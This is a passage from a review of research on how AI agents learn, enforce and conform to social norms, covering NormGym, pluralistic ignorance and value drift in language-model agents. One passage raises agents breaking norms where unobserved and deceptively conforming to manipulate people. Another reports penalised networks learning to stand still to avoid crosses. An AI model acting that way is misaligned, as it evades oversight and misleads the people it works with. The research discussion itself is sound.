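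In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) simulated a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous, but the harm came too late for agents to connect it easily with what they had eaten. A taboo on these berries helped because other agents punished those who ate them. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish and comply, apparently because enforcing it gave them practice. It also improved results in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later account of this work, notes that almost all societies have rules about proper clothing, language and gestures.

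A newcomer can't work out such rules by thinking about what is fair or healthy. Nothing about hunting implies that feathers must be dark, so the newcomer has to learn this by seeing whom people mock.

### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that can learn what their group punishes without being given a list of candidate rules. Each agent trains a classifier, here a neural network, on a public record of when agents punished one another and when they could have but didn't. The classifier uses an observation of another agent to predict whether the group would punish it. The agent that trained the classifier earns a bonus for punishing in line with the prediction and loses twice as much for punishing against it.

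In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour's berries grow faster when that colour covers more of the field. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. They therefore need to agree on a colour, and some of them have to spend time planting it. Agents with classifiers earned more than agents without them, and their leading colour covered more than half of the field on average. Both groups punished about equally often, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents punished.

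However, some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the agents then enforced it. These agents had learned their group's norm correctly, but they would all have been better off with a different one.

In a second game about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did worse than agents with the public record, but better than agents without a classifier. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after a while, because otherwise the gains soon disappeared. One possible reason is that a classifier forgets how the group treats an offence once nobody commits it, much as the Otago agents deleted norms that everyone obeyed.

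### NormGym

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps, but a language-model agent that joins a new group would have to learn the group's norms much faster. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* with a newcomer to a simulated café, where each of the six to ten agents wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Any agent that breaks the café's one hidden norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

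Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary, so that a model couldn't simply recall them from its training. They fall into four families:

- *Access* norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
- *Procedure* norms (11) restrict how or when an agent may act. For example, nobody may move on two consecutive turns.
- *Coordination* norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
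- *Allocation* norms (11) govern who gets what. For example, agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step the model receives a picture of the scene and outputs a move, its current belief about the norm, and its confidence in that belief. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. The model then keeps its final belief for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a new place, such as a bank or a library.

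Reaching a goal earns 10 points and breaking the norm loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. *Joint success* means reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

| Joint success | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
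| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result per norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

(The first five columns are for the café.)

The models had little trouble navigating. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café but often broke the norm on the way. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five in six of its failures, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. Four smaller open-weight models had an overall joint success rate of at most 4%, in the café or elsewhere.

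The 88% figure for humans is higher than a typical person would achieve because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the tasks, not to measure average human ability.

They also trained a separate simple neural network for each norm by trial and error, for a million steps. Without penalties, these networks reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, joint success was still only 8% to 13%, depending on the type of network. The networks spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of test episodes they only waited. They seem to have learned to avoid red crosses by standing still.

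### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' written beliefs changed during the 200 steps. Another language model scored each belief against the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the scores they checked. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm.

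The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own violations.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves, none of which was punished with a cross. The model revised its belief only when one of its own moves earned a cross at step 96. Even if the café punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 violations going unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

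The design may exaggerate the difference between a model's own violations and those of others. When the newcomer gets a cross, the program reports it in text and keeps the event in the newcomer's memory. Another agent's cross appears only in the picture, for one step. The memory lists where the other agents were but not whether they got crosses, so a model that doesn't mention a cross in its own reasoning loses that evidence. The missing record is a weaker explanation for the 173 ignored moves, because each new picture showed agents moving close to one another without any crosses.

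If the asymmetry is real, agents with different histories will infer different norms from the same scene. Suppose two copies of a model are in the café, and the first gets a cross for leaving by the bottom door while the second watches. Both see the same move and the same cross, so a Bayesian observer who knew the rules of the café would draw the same conclusion from either position. But the first copy is more likely to revise its belief about the norm. Li and colleagues never put two newcomers in one café, so this is an extrapolation from how single newcomers behaved.

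Such disagreements would be harder to avoid than the ones that arise because agents see different events. Giving both copies a complete view of the café wouldn't help if each one mainly learns from what happens to itself. A cautious agent could also learn less than a careless one because it breaks fewer norms. Learning from violations also burdens other people. Li and colleagues imagine a robot in a care home that has to learn where to walk and how residents queue for snacks. If it mostly learns from its own violations, it will have to get in the residents' way before it learns these norms.

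### Training and its limits

Training improved norm learning only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, further on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with three episodes per norm. Its joint success in the café was 0% before this training. The best result afterwards, 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), came from training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm.

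Training on judgment alone left joint success at 0%, even though the share of moves the model judged correctly rose from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 80%. The model apparently couldn't use this skill to learn and follow a norm over a long interaction. None of the training made it revise its beliefs much after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

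NormGym is also simpler than most places where an agent would work. Each community has one norm that never changes, the other agents follow a script, and every violation brings an immediate and visible sanction. Models could do worse where people object late, quietly or inconsistently. But newer models may do better than those Li and colleagues tested, which were available in September 2026.

### Mistaking a habit for a norm

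Even when a model finds the true norm, it may add others. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly learned how the queue bends but also concluded that agents should leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. Across all 50 norms, 43% of the rules in its final beliefs had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only restated the task. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian newcomer had a similar problem.

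An agent can also mistake another agent's personal habit for a group norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an online debate. A newcomer tries to answer difficult exam questions, and two other agents share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden norm. Otherwise, it gets the reply "No response." The 48 norms are arbitrary, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Remembering the last ten debates was not enough to learn the norms, even with a version of Claude Sonnet. A separate module that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm helped considerably, though results varied with the norm and the model.

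Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents quirks that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the quirks were a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's module inferred that every message had to contain all four. Modules designed to track sanctions copied fewer quirks, but still many. Alcaraz had warned about this confusion between personal and group norms.

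Making the quirks harder to fit into a message didn't solve the problem. In another test, messages were limited to 200 words, and the quirks included writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all models and modules, whereas a selective agent would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. The word limit may explain part of this, because it would make a norm such as "write in more than 400 words" impossible to follow. Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a downside for them.

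GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a related test in NormGym. Li and colleagues chose eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of the norms perfectly. It did worse on the other two, which prohibited leaving by a particular door, and in one case it interpreted the pauses as rules about queueing and right of way. It probably did better partly because it already learned these norms easily and because violations brought a clear red cross instead of silence.

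### Competence and bad norms

An agent can be very good at learning norms and still have no grounds for refusing a bad one, such as early marriage. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms may discriminate unfairly, and their agents have no safeguard against learning and enforcing such a norm.

Competence may even help an agent break good norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes competence from *normative compliance*, which means following a community's norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A competent but noncompliant agent could achieve its goals with few penalties by breaking norms where nobody is likely to notice. Wynn and colleagues warn that models that smoothly adopt a group's conventions could also more easily conform deceptively and manipulate people.

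In reply to the objection about bad norms, the essay suggests that AI agents shouldn't decide which norms a society keeps. People change their norms through legislatures, courts and elections, as they did when they required seatbelts and made businesses serve customers of all races. An AI agent that imposed its own values would take some of this power away from them. Hadfield and colleagues propose new institutions, such as citizen juries, that agents could consult when they are unsure what a community allows.

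They also point out that communities exist within larger ones. A religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but the law doesn't let it abuse children. A competent agent would have to consider the wider society's norms, and could refuse to help with an early marriage because the law prohibits it. This works only where such a law exists and people enforce it.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who judges one's conduct. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even for something nobody would blame them for. An agent with such a spectator could refuse a cruel norm that all its neighbours support. But it would then be applying a standard beyond what the group punishes, which looks a lot like having values of its own. The essay's formal measure of compliance has no such standard. It counts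 an agent's punishable actions, so in a community that punishes parents for refusing an early marriage, refusing would count against the agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent that can't follow every rule should give up the silly ones first. But a scolding for walking the wrong way round a fountain can look exactly like a scolding for littering. To know which rule to give up, the agent has to understand what helps or harms people, and it may not be able to learn that from sanctions alone.

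Developers can give an agent values without giving it a rigid list. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that constitutions, the written principles developers use to train a model, should in principle work better in new circumstances if they favour judgment over fixed rules. Hadfield's criticism of fixed values may therefore apply less to such constitutions.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a kind of normative competence that goes beyond superficial compliance. Agents would identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires can't explain. They could then use contractualist reasoning about those norms, roughly asking which rules the people affected could agree to. Such an agent could correctly infer that a community expects girls to marry early and still reject the norm because the girls have good reason to object.

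## When most members privately reject the norm an agent infers

An agent can correctly infer that a community enforces early marriage and still be wrong about what its members want. Perhaps most parents dislike the practice, but each believes that the others approve of it, so they marry off their daughters and criticise anyone who doesn't. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Miller (2023) points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the members of such a group are confidently mistaken about what the group thinks, rather than unsure. An agent that weighs, internalises or follows the group's norm may then be deferring to a preference that hardly anybody has.

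An early example comes from a survey of American college students published in 1931. Most White fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them because they believed most other members objected.

The best-known studies are four that Prentice and Miller published in 1993 about drinking at Princeton. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) describes them in detail. In the first, students rated themselves as much less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student. But the average of their own ratings is the average student's comfort, so they were wrong as a group unless they misreported their own feelings. The second study found the same result with questions about friends instead of the average student, and with the order of the questions reversed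 for half the participants.

The third study followed second-year students for about eight weeks. The men's attitudes and drinking moved towards what they mistakenly thought was the norm, while the women kept their attitudes and felt more alienated. The men were in effect internalising a norm their classmates didn't hold, and this could eventually turn it into the actual norm. In the fourth study, students who thought others disliked a new ban on beer kegs more than they did were less willing to protest against it.

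Part of the explanation is that people interpret the same behaviour differently in themselves and in others. In an experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants read an almost incomprehensible paper and could ask the experimenter for help. They guessed that 37% of the others would ask, but nobody did. Each knew that embarrassment had kept them quiet, and many apparently assumed that the others had understood.

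In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) distinguish pluralistic ignorance from *preference falsification*, in which people hide what they want because they expect sanctions. The two often occur together, but a parent who knows that all her neighbours secretly agree with her could still keep quiet if she expects them to punish her anyway.

### The emperor's dilemma

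People who dislike a rule may still scold others for breaking it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) suggests that people who comply only to fit in worry that others can tell, so they scold somebody else to look sincere.

Their simulation places 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few *true believers* support the norm and always comply. Everyone else is a doubter who would rather break it. A doubter's conviction, S, lies between 0 and 0.38, and enforcing the norm has an extra cost, K, of 0.125. The pressure on a doubter is the share of neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who push people to break it. The doubter decides as follows:

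- If the pressure is above S, it complies.
- If the pressure is above S + K, it also enforces the norm.

A true believer has a conviction of 1 and enforces the norm whenever more than an eighth of its neighbours are breaking it. Doubters who still break the norm can push others to break it too only if their conviction multiplied by the share of their neighbours who comply exceeds K.

Suppose the norm is that nobody may eat in the park, and visitors sit on blankets in a grid. Three true believers sit one behind another, and every other visitor is a doubter with a conviction of 0.2. A doubter then stops eating if at least two neighbours scold eaters, and starts scolding too if at least three do. At first all the doubters are eating. They decide in this order:

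| Turn | Who decides | Neighbours already scolding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three believers | None | They see six or seven neighbours eating and start scolding. |
| 2 | The two doubters on either side of the middle believer | Three believers | They stop eating and scold. |
| 3 | The four doubters beside the front and back believers | Two believers, one doubter | They stop eating and scold. |
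| 4 | The two doubters at the ends of the believers' column | One believer, two doubters | They stop eating and scold. |
| 5 | The four doubters at the corners of this block | One believer, two doubters | They stop eating and scold. |
| 6 | The ten doubters in the columns on either side | At least three doubters | They stop eating and scold. |

The believers now see nobody eating, so they stop scolding. The rule persists even without their support, because each of the 22 doubters still has at least three other doubters scolding nearby.

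(Centola and colleagues' own illustration is similar, except that the doubters in turn 2 first encourage people to break the norm and then switch sides. With the published thresholds, no single level of conviction would produce both reactions.)

### Where an unpopular norm can spread

When every agent could see every other, a handful of believers had no effect, and it took about a third of the population to start a cascade. Five believers scattered at random among 995 doubters also failed to start one. But when the few believers were grouped together, a cascade was almost unavoidable, and an equal number of equally determined opponents couldn't stop it.

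More believers could even make the norm less widespread. A believer surrounded by people who comply sees no need to scold anyone, so small pockets of doubters can keep ignoring the norm. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers could make the norm widespread but 500 could not.

Links to distant strangers also hindered the norm. Replacing more than about 1% of local links with random ones made cascades smaller and rarer, and above 10% they didn't occur. On the regular grid, two nearby people who aren't adjacent can share three neighbours, which is enough for enforcement to spread from one to the other. Random links reduce this overlap and give doubters a more representative view of the population.

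In one run, compliance fell sharply after step 80 even though more people came to believe in the norm. Every doubter was enforcing it by that step, and doubters who had enforced it for long enough could internalise it. These converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped scolding others, which relieved the pressure on the remaining doubters. By step 600, two thirds of the population was refusing to comply.

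The model is a thought experiment, and Centola and colleagues know of no empirical work that clearly favours their mechanism over the alternatives. Real neighbours may also know one another too well to be misled about the norm. Their paper cites a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, which found that close local ties made people's beliefs about the norm more accurate, because friends admitted to each other that they broke it.

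### Telling a supported norm from an unsupported one

A newcomer who arrives after the cascade would see that nobody eats and that visitors warn one another not to. It would see much the same if everyone sincerely objected to eating. An Otago agent would add "do not eat" to its group norms after asking a neighbour, who would presumably confirm the rule to look sincere. The agent would be right about what others enforce, as in the Otago park, where the personal norm of four punishers became the group's. But if supported and unsupported norms produce equally many scoldings, each scolding has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether people support the rule, so the agent could not learn whether they do by observing more scoldings.

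Private reports could correct an agent's mistaken belief that a group supports a rule. Suppose 80% of visitors would admit in confidence that they mind breaches of the rule if it had real support, and 20% would if it didn't. The agent asks four visitors, and three say they don't mind. This divides the odds of real support by 16, so a belief of 0.5 falls to about 0.06. The visitors must trust the agent to keep their answers private. Open discussion in small groups may also correct such beliefs. Wardwell found that a six-day hiking trip, on which new students discussed their worries about university, helped correct their beliefs about drinking norms.

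Private behaviour is a second source of evidence about whether members accept a norm. In the 1930s, Schanck studied a religious community whose members publicly endorsed norms against gambling, smoking and drinking, and broke them in private. Such violations do not by themselves show that members reject a norm, because people also break rules they sincerely believe in.

The agent could also consider how much enforcers sacrifice to enforce the norm (K in the model). This is informative early in a cascade. With the original K of 0.125, three scolding neighbours are enough to recruit about two thirds of doubters, whose convictions vary in the full model. They would recruit a third if K were 0.25 and none if it were 0.375. But once all eight neighbours are scolding, every doubter would join in even at a K of 0.6. Willingness to sacrifice something to enforce a norm is therefore good evidence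 of conviction only where people aren't under pressure to enforce it.

### Opinions that people don't hold

Asking people openly has its own problem, since they may shade their answers towards what they think others expect. Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of different belief facets on agents' decision*, gave simulated merchants this habit:

$$\text{voiced opinion} = w \times \text{own belief} + (1-w) \times \text{perceived norm}$$

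The weight w that an agent gives its own rating depends on its personality. Suppose every merchant privately rates the importance of a rule at 0.2 but thinks the others rate it at 0.8, and that w is 0.25. Everyone will then voice an opinion of 0.65, and a newcomer who assumes this is what they privately think will greatly overestimate support for the rule.

The merchants would slowly discover that most of them privately reject the norm. In the model, an agent listens to close acquaintances with at least as much experience as itself, and gives new information a weight of 70%. If six of its ten acquaintances qualify and private beliefs don't change, its estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.74 after one round and to 0.40 after ten. The estimate keeps falling because each opinion reflects a little of what the speaker privately believes. If w were zero, it would stay at 0.8.

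People can misjudge one another even when nobody lies. In Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, agents support an old norm (x = −1), support a new one (x = 1) or stay silent (x = 0), and maximise

$$u = bx - c|x| + k_1yx + k_2\tilde{y}x$$

Here b is the benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of taking a side, y is the agent's own attitude and ỹ is what it believes the average attitude to be. For example, a parent might moderately oppose early marriage (y = 0.5) but think her neighbours strongly favour it (ỹ = −0.8), with b and c both at 0.2. If she gives both attitudes a weight of 1, she gets −0.3 from opposing the practice, −0.1 from supporting it and 0 from silence, so she says nothing. If she raises the weight on her neighbours' attitude to 2, she gets 0.7 from supporting the practice, so she supports it publicly despite opposing it herself.

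When a better norm appears in this model, agents' private attitudes change before their beliefs about others do. The gap between the two grows and later closes, so surveys of the same society at different times could lead to opposite conclusions. The paper suggests that this lag may explain a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people would give part of their income to fight climate change but thought far fewer others would. Unlike in Gavrilets's earlier model, the old norm can also survive indefinitely despite the new one's benefits, because agents choose between distinct options and can't shift gradually.

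### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

If false beliefs sustain a norm, correcting them should change what people do. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this with young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically made the final decision on whether their wives worked. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, even among their neighbours.

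The researchers then told a random part of the sample how much support there really was. These men were more willing than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, at a cost to themselves. Four months later, their wives were more likely than the other men's wives to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate recruitment experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues gave randomly chosen women the same kind of information, which led some to switch from a temporary job at home to one outside it.

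Because the information was assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause than the surveys. It is less clear why the information worked. The men may have expected less disapproval, or they may have taken other men's support as a sign that working was a good idea. Applications and interviews also don't necessarily lead to a job.

A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation among both men and women. But the pattern of answers was markedly different for questions about how a mother's work affects her family. People may misjudge others' support for a general principle but not their reservations about it. Collis, in *Shaping gender norms*, considers it an open question whether such information would change behaviour outside Saudi Arabia.

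The direction of the error also matters, as Alger points out. Suppose a visitor uses the bin only if at least 40% of others do. If she thinks that 30% do and learns that the real figure is 60%, she will start using it. If she thinks that 60% do and learns that the real figure is 30%, she will stop. Where people face real punishment, knowing that others secretly agree may not be enough to make them speak up. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand's model suggests that in societies with strict norms, anonymity or legal protection for those who speak up would help more than information.

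### Taking one's own norm for the group's

The opposite error is social projection, in which an agent assumes that others share its norm. Miller explains that the two errors can occur together. Suppose four students rate their own comfort with drinking at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the true average is 5. If each student guesses that the group's average is halfway between 5 and their own rating, the guesses are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Every guess is wrong, but they average 5. If each guess were 2 higher, the guesses would still rise with the students' own ratings, but they would average 7, which is pluralistic ignorance.

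Projection errors cancel out only across a group whose views vary around the true average, so they don't cancel for a single newcomer or for several newcomers from the same place. A visitor from a town where everyone hates litter could take one scolding as proof that everyone in the park agrees with her.

The merchants in Afshar Sedigh and colleagues' model make a related mistake by assuming that the acquaintances they don't listen to see the norm as they do. If the merchant in the example listened to all ten acquaintances, its estimate after ten rounds would be 0.29 instead of 0.40.

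Some projection is reasonable, however, for a typical member of a group with an unpopular norm. Her own dislike of the rule is one private report, and the only one she can be sure is honest. With the percentages used earlier, it should lower her belief that the rule has real support from 0.5 to 0.2. Students who felt uneasy about drinking would have been more accurate had they assumed that others felt the same. An outsider can't reason this way, because its preferences weren't formed in the group and are weak evidence of what members prefer.

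### When to defer

Whether an agent should defer to a norm that most members privately reject depends on why it would defer. If it only wants to avoid sanctions, it needs to know what people enforce, and their private opinions hardly matter. If it defers because it respects what the members want, or because so many people probably have a good reason, then public compliance and scolding aren't enough to justify deferring. The gap between private views and the perceived norm can be modest. In the common-pool game in China, participants thought others approved of taking only about two points more than they themselves thought right. For a norm as harmful as early marriage, even a small chance that most parents oppose it would justify asking them in private before deferring.

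An agent that can't find out whether most members privately reject a norm can still comply with it without enforcing it. If the two doubters in turn 2 had put away their lunch but scolded nobody, the four doubters in turn 3 would have had only two scolding neighbours. They would have stopped eating without scolding anyone, and the rule would never have spread beyond those six doubters.

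## Do language-model agents keep their own values in a group?

Most views on what an agent should do when norms conflict assume that it has a norm of its own to set against the group's. People usually do. This is less certain for a language-model agent, because the values it expresses can come from several places:

- *Training.* A model picks up tendencies from the human text it learns to predict, and from later training that rewards some answers over others. It carries these into every conversation.
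- *A role description.* The prompt may tell the model to act as a devout farmer, or as a park visitor who hates litter.
- *Memory.* The program may keep a record of the agent's earlier interactions and add it to later prompts.

A description that mentions litter gives an agent a personal norm only if the agent then behaves differently from one without that description.

### Values from a role description

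Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, distinguish two things an agent has to do. *Instantiation* means expressing its assigned values when it first starts talking, and *retention* means still expressing them after many conversations.

The researchers built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs. Each persona had its respondent's age, job, religion and other details, and a position on two dimensions of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and trust.

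Pairs of personas then held 3,895 conversations, about six per persona, discussing claims on 15 topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, a model summarised what the agent had argued, whether its stance had changed, and how the discussion might affect its values in the short and long term. The program added this summary to the agent's memory, so an agent could in principle develop new values from experience.

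Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each agent expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| The same, if a balanced position also counts | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% as assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
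| In the middle on both dimensions at the end (19.8% as assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Drift was low, in that agents mostly kept the values they expressed at the start, but more than half never clearly expressed the values they were assigned. The simulated society therefore ended up with far fewer moderates than the survey sample, and with more agents holding some combinations of values that are rare among real respondents, such as secular and survival-oriented.

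The design probably also made drift look rarer. The prompt described values as deeply ingrained and slow to change, and it repeated the role description at every turn. The judge rated an agent's first two conversations together with its whole history, which included those two.

Other experiments have found faster drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites one in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because instructions at the top have less influence as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most.

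Training may also explain why so many agents failed at the start, but the topics could have contributed. It's hard to discuss unemployment benefits without mentioning economic security, which counts as a survival value. Replies were also limited to about 30 words, and agents have little reason to bring up religion in a debate about irrigation. The judge agreed only moderately with two human raters (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are rough, although all three models shifted in the same direction.

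Atif and colleagues found that telling an agent to be persuasive multiplied its odds of failing to express its assigned values by three to five. Removing the demographic details and leaving only the values raised the success rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Perhaps describing an elderly villager leads a model to rely on its assumptions about elderly villagers and give less weight to the listed values. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because this test used only 82 personas and a smaller share of them held middle positions, which agents had the most trouble expressing.

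Agents outside the laboratory also seem to depart from their self-descriptions. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They compared agents' posts and comments with their self-descriptions, using a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions would pass. Only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed. This comparison measures similarity of subject matter more than of values, and over half of all posts were commands for a token-trading scheme, which probably lowered the figure for posts.

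Feng and colleagues think social rewards partly explain why agents' posts differ from their descriptions, because the posts moved further from the descriptions after one got many upvotes. But Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook agents ignored feedback and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. They attribute how an agent develops to its underlying model or its initial prompt. A character assigned in the prompt could therefore still influence an agent, but the agent's public description was evidently a poor guide to that character.

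### How values spread between agents

If an agent does express some value, how easily can others change it? Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, tested this with 56 values from a survey by Schwartz, the psychologist who had earlier studied personal norms and helping. An agent reads five other agents' answers to a question about a value, some of which the researchers have pushed to an extreme, and then gives its own. A judge scores all the answers from 0 to 10. The agent's score, y, roughly follows a straight line:

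$$y = \beta\bar{x} + c$$

Here x̄ is the average score of the answers the agent read, and β is its susceptibility to them. At β = 0 the others' answers don't affect its score, and at β = 1 its score rises by as much as their average does. The average β was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If the other agents' average rises by three points, Llama's score therefore rises by about one point and Gemma's by almost two.

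The influence of other agents also varied by value. They had little effect on Qwen's answers about true friendship and self-discipline, but a large effect on its answers about preserving one's public image. So an agent may have something like a firm personal norm on one question and none on another.

These differences grow when agents pass answers along. Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, where each layer read the previous layer's answers, and compared values with susceptibilities of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer multiplied a shift in a value by its susceptibility, 94%, 21% and 2% of the shift would remain after three layers. The simulations showed the same order. The most susceptible value stayed far from its starting point, and the least susceptible soon returned to it. Influencing a central agent changed the outcome more than influencing one at the edge, and an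 agent passed on less of the shift when it also heard from many unaffected agents.

In a more realistic test, one agent planned a text, a second drafted it and a third revised it. The researchers instructed only the planner to favour a certain value, such as national security, but the value reached the final text almost undiminished.

These measurements cover what agents express, so an agent that repeats its neighbours' values may just be continuing the text in its context. Atif and colleagues also point out that ValueFlow assumes agents have stable values.

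### Conformity to a majority

More is known about conformity on questions of fact. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), a model reads the same wrong answer from several supposed participants before it answers. The setup copies the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. Models often abandoned correct answers they had given alone, especially when the majority was large or the model was unsure.

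Newer models still conform, but within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to establish which words it preferred. It then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that the other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

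With ten other participants, the models chose the group's word more often by these amounts:

- 49 percentage points if it was a word they sometimes gave themselves
- 30 points if they had never given it but it meant nearly the same as their favourite
- 24 points if it shared only some of the meaning
- 0 points if the meaning was very different

Five participants had almost as much influence as ten. A group could easily move a model between answers that were already plausible to it, but could hardly move it towards one that wasn't. Filling in a missing word is very different from answering a moral question, but if values work the same way, a group might persuade an agent to tolerate a little litter but not early marriage. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model further, though they didn't test this.

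Models also conform more to peers from their own group than to peers from another, at least when they answer without reasoning first. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models by showing them a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" produced the effect. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7% and most of the difference between groups disappeared.

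A model might follow a majority only because the majority is probably right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* removes this reason by asking which fruit should decorate a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt gives the model a private preference, such as an apple, and then reports that other people at the meeting prefer a banana. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but switched much more often when the vote would count in its performance evaluation. This looks like a response to expected disapproval. But the preference the models gave up was one line in a prompt, so the experiment can't show whether they would give up a value from training as easily.

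Conformity can also produce consensus in a group where nobody cares about the outcome. De Marzo, Castellano and García, whose result *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) examines, found that the probability that a model adopts an opinion is about

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(km) + 1]$$

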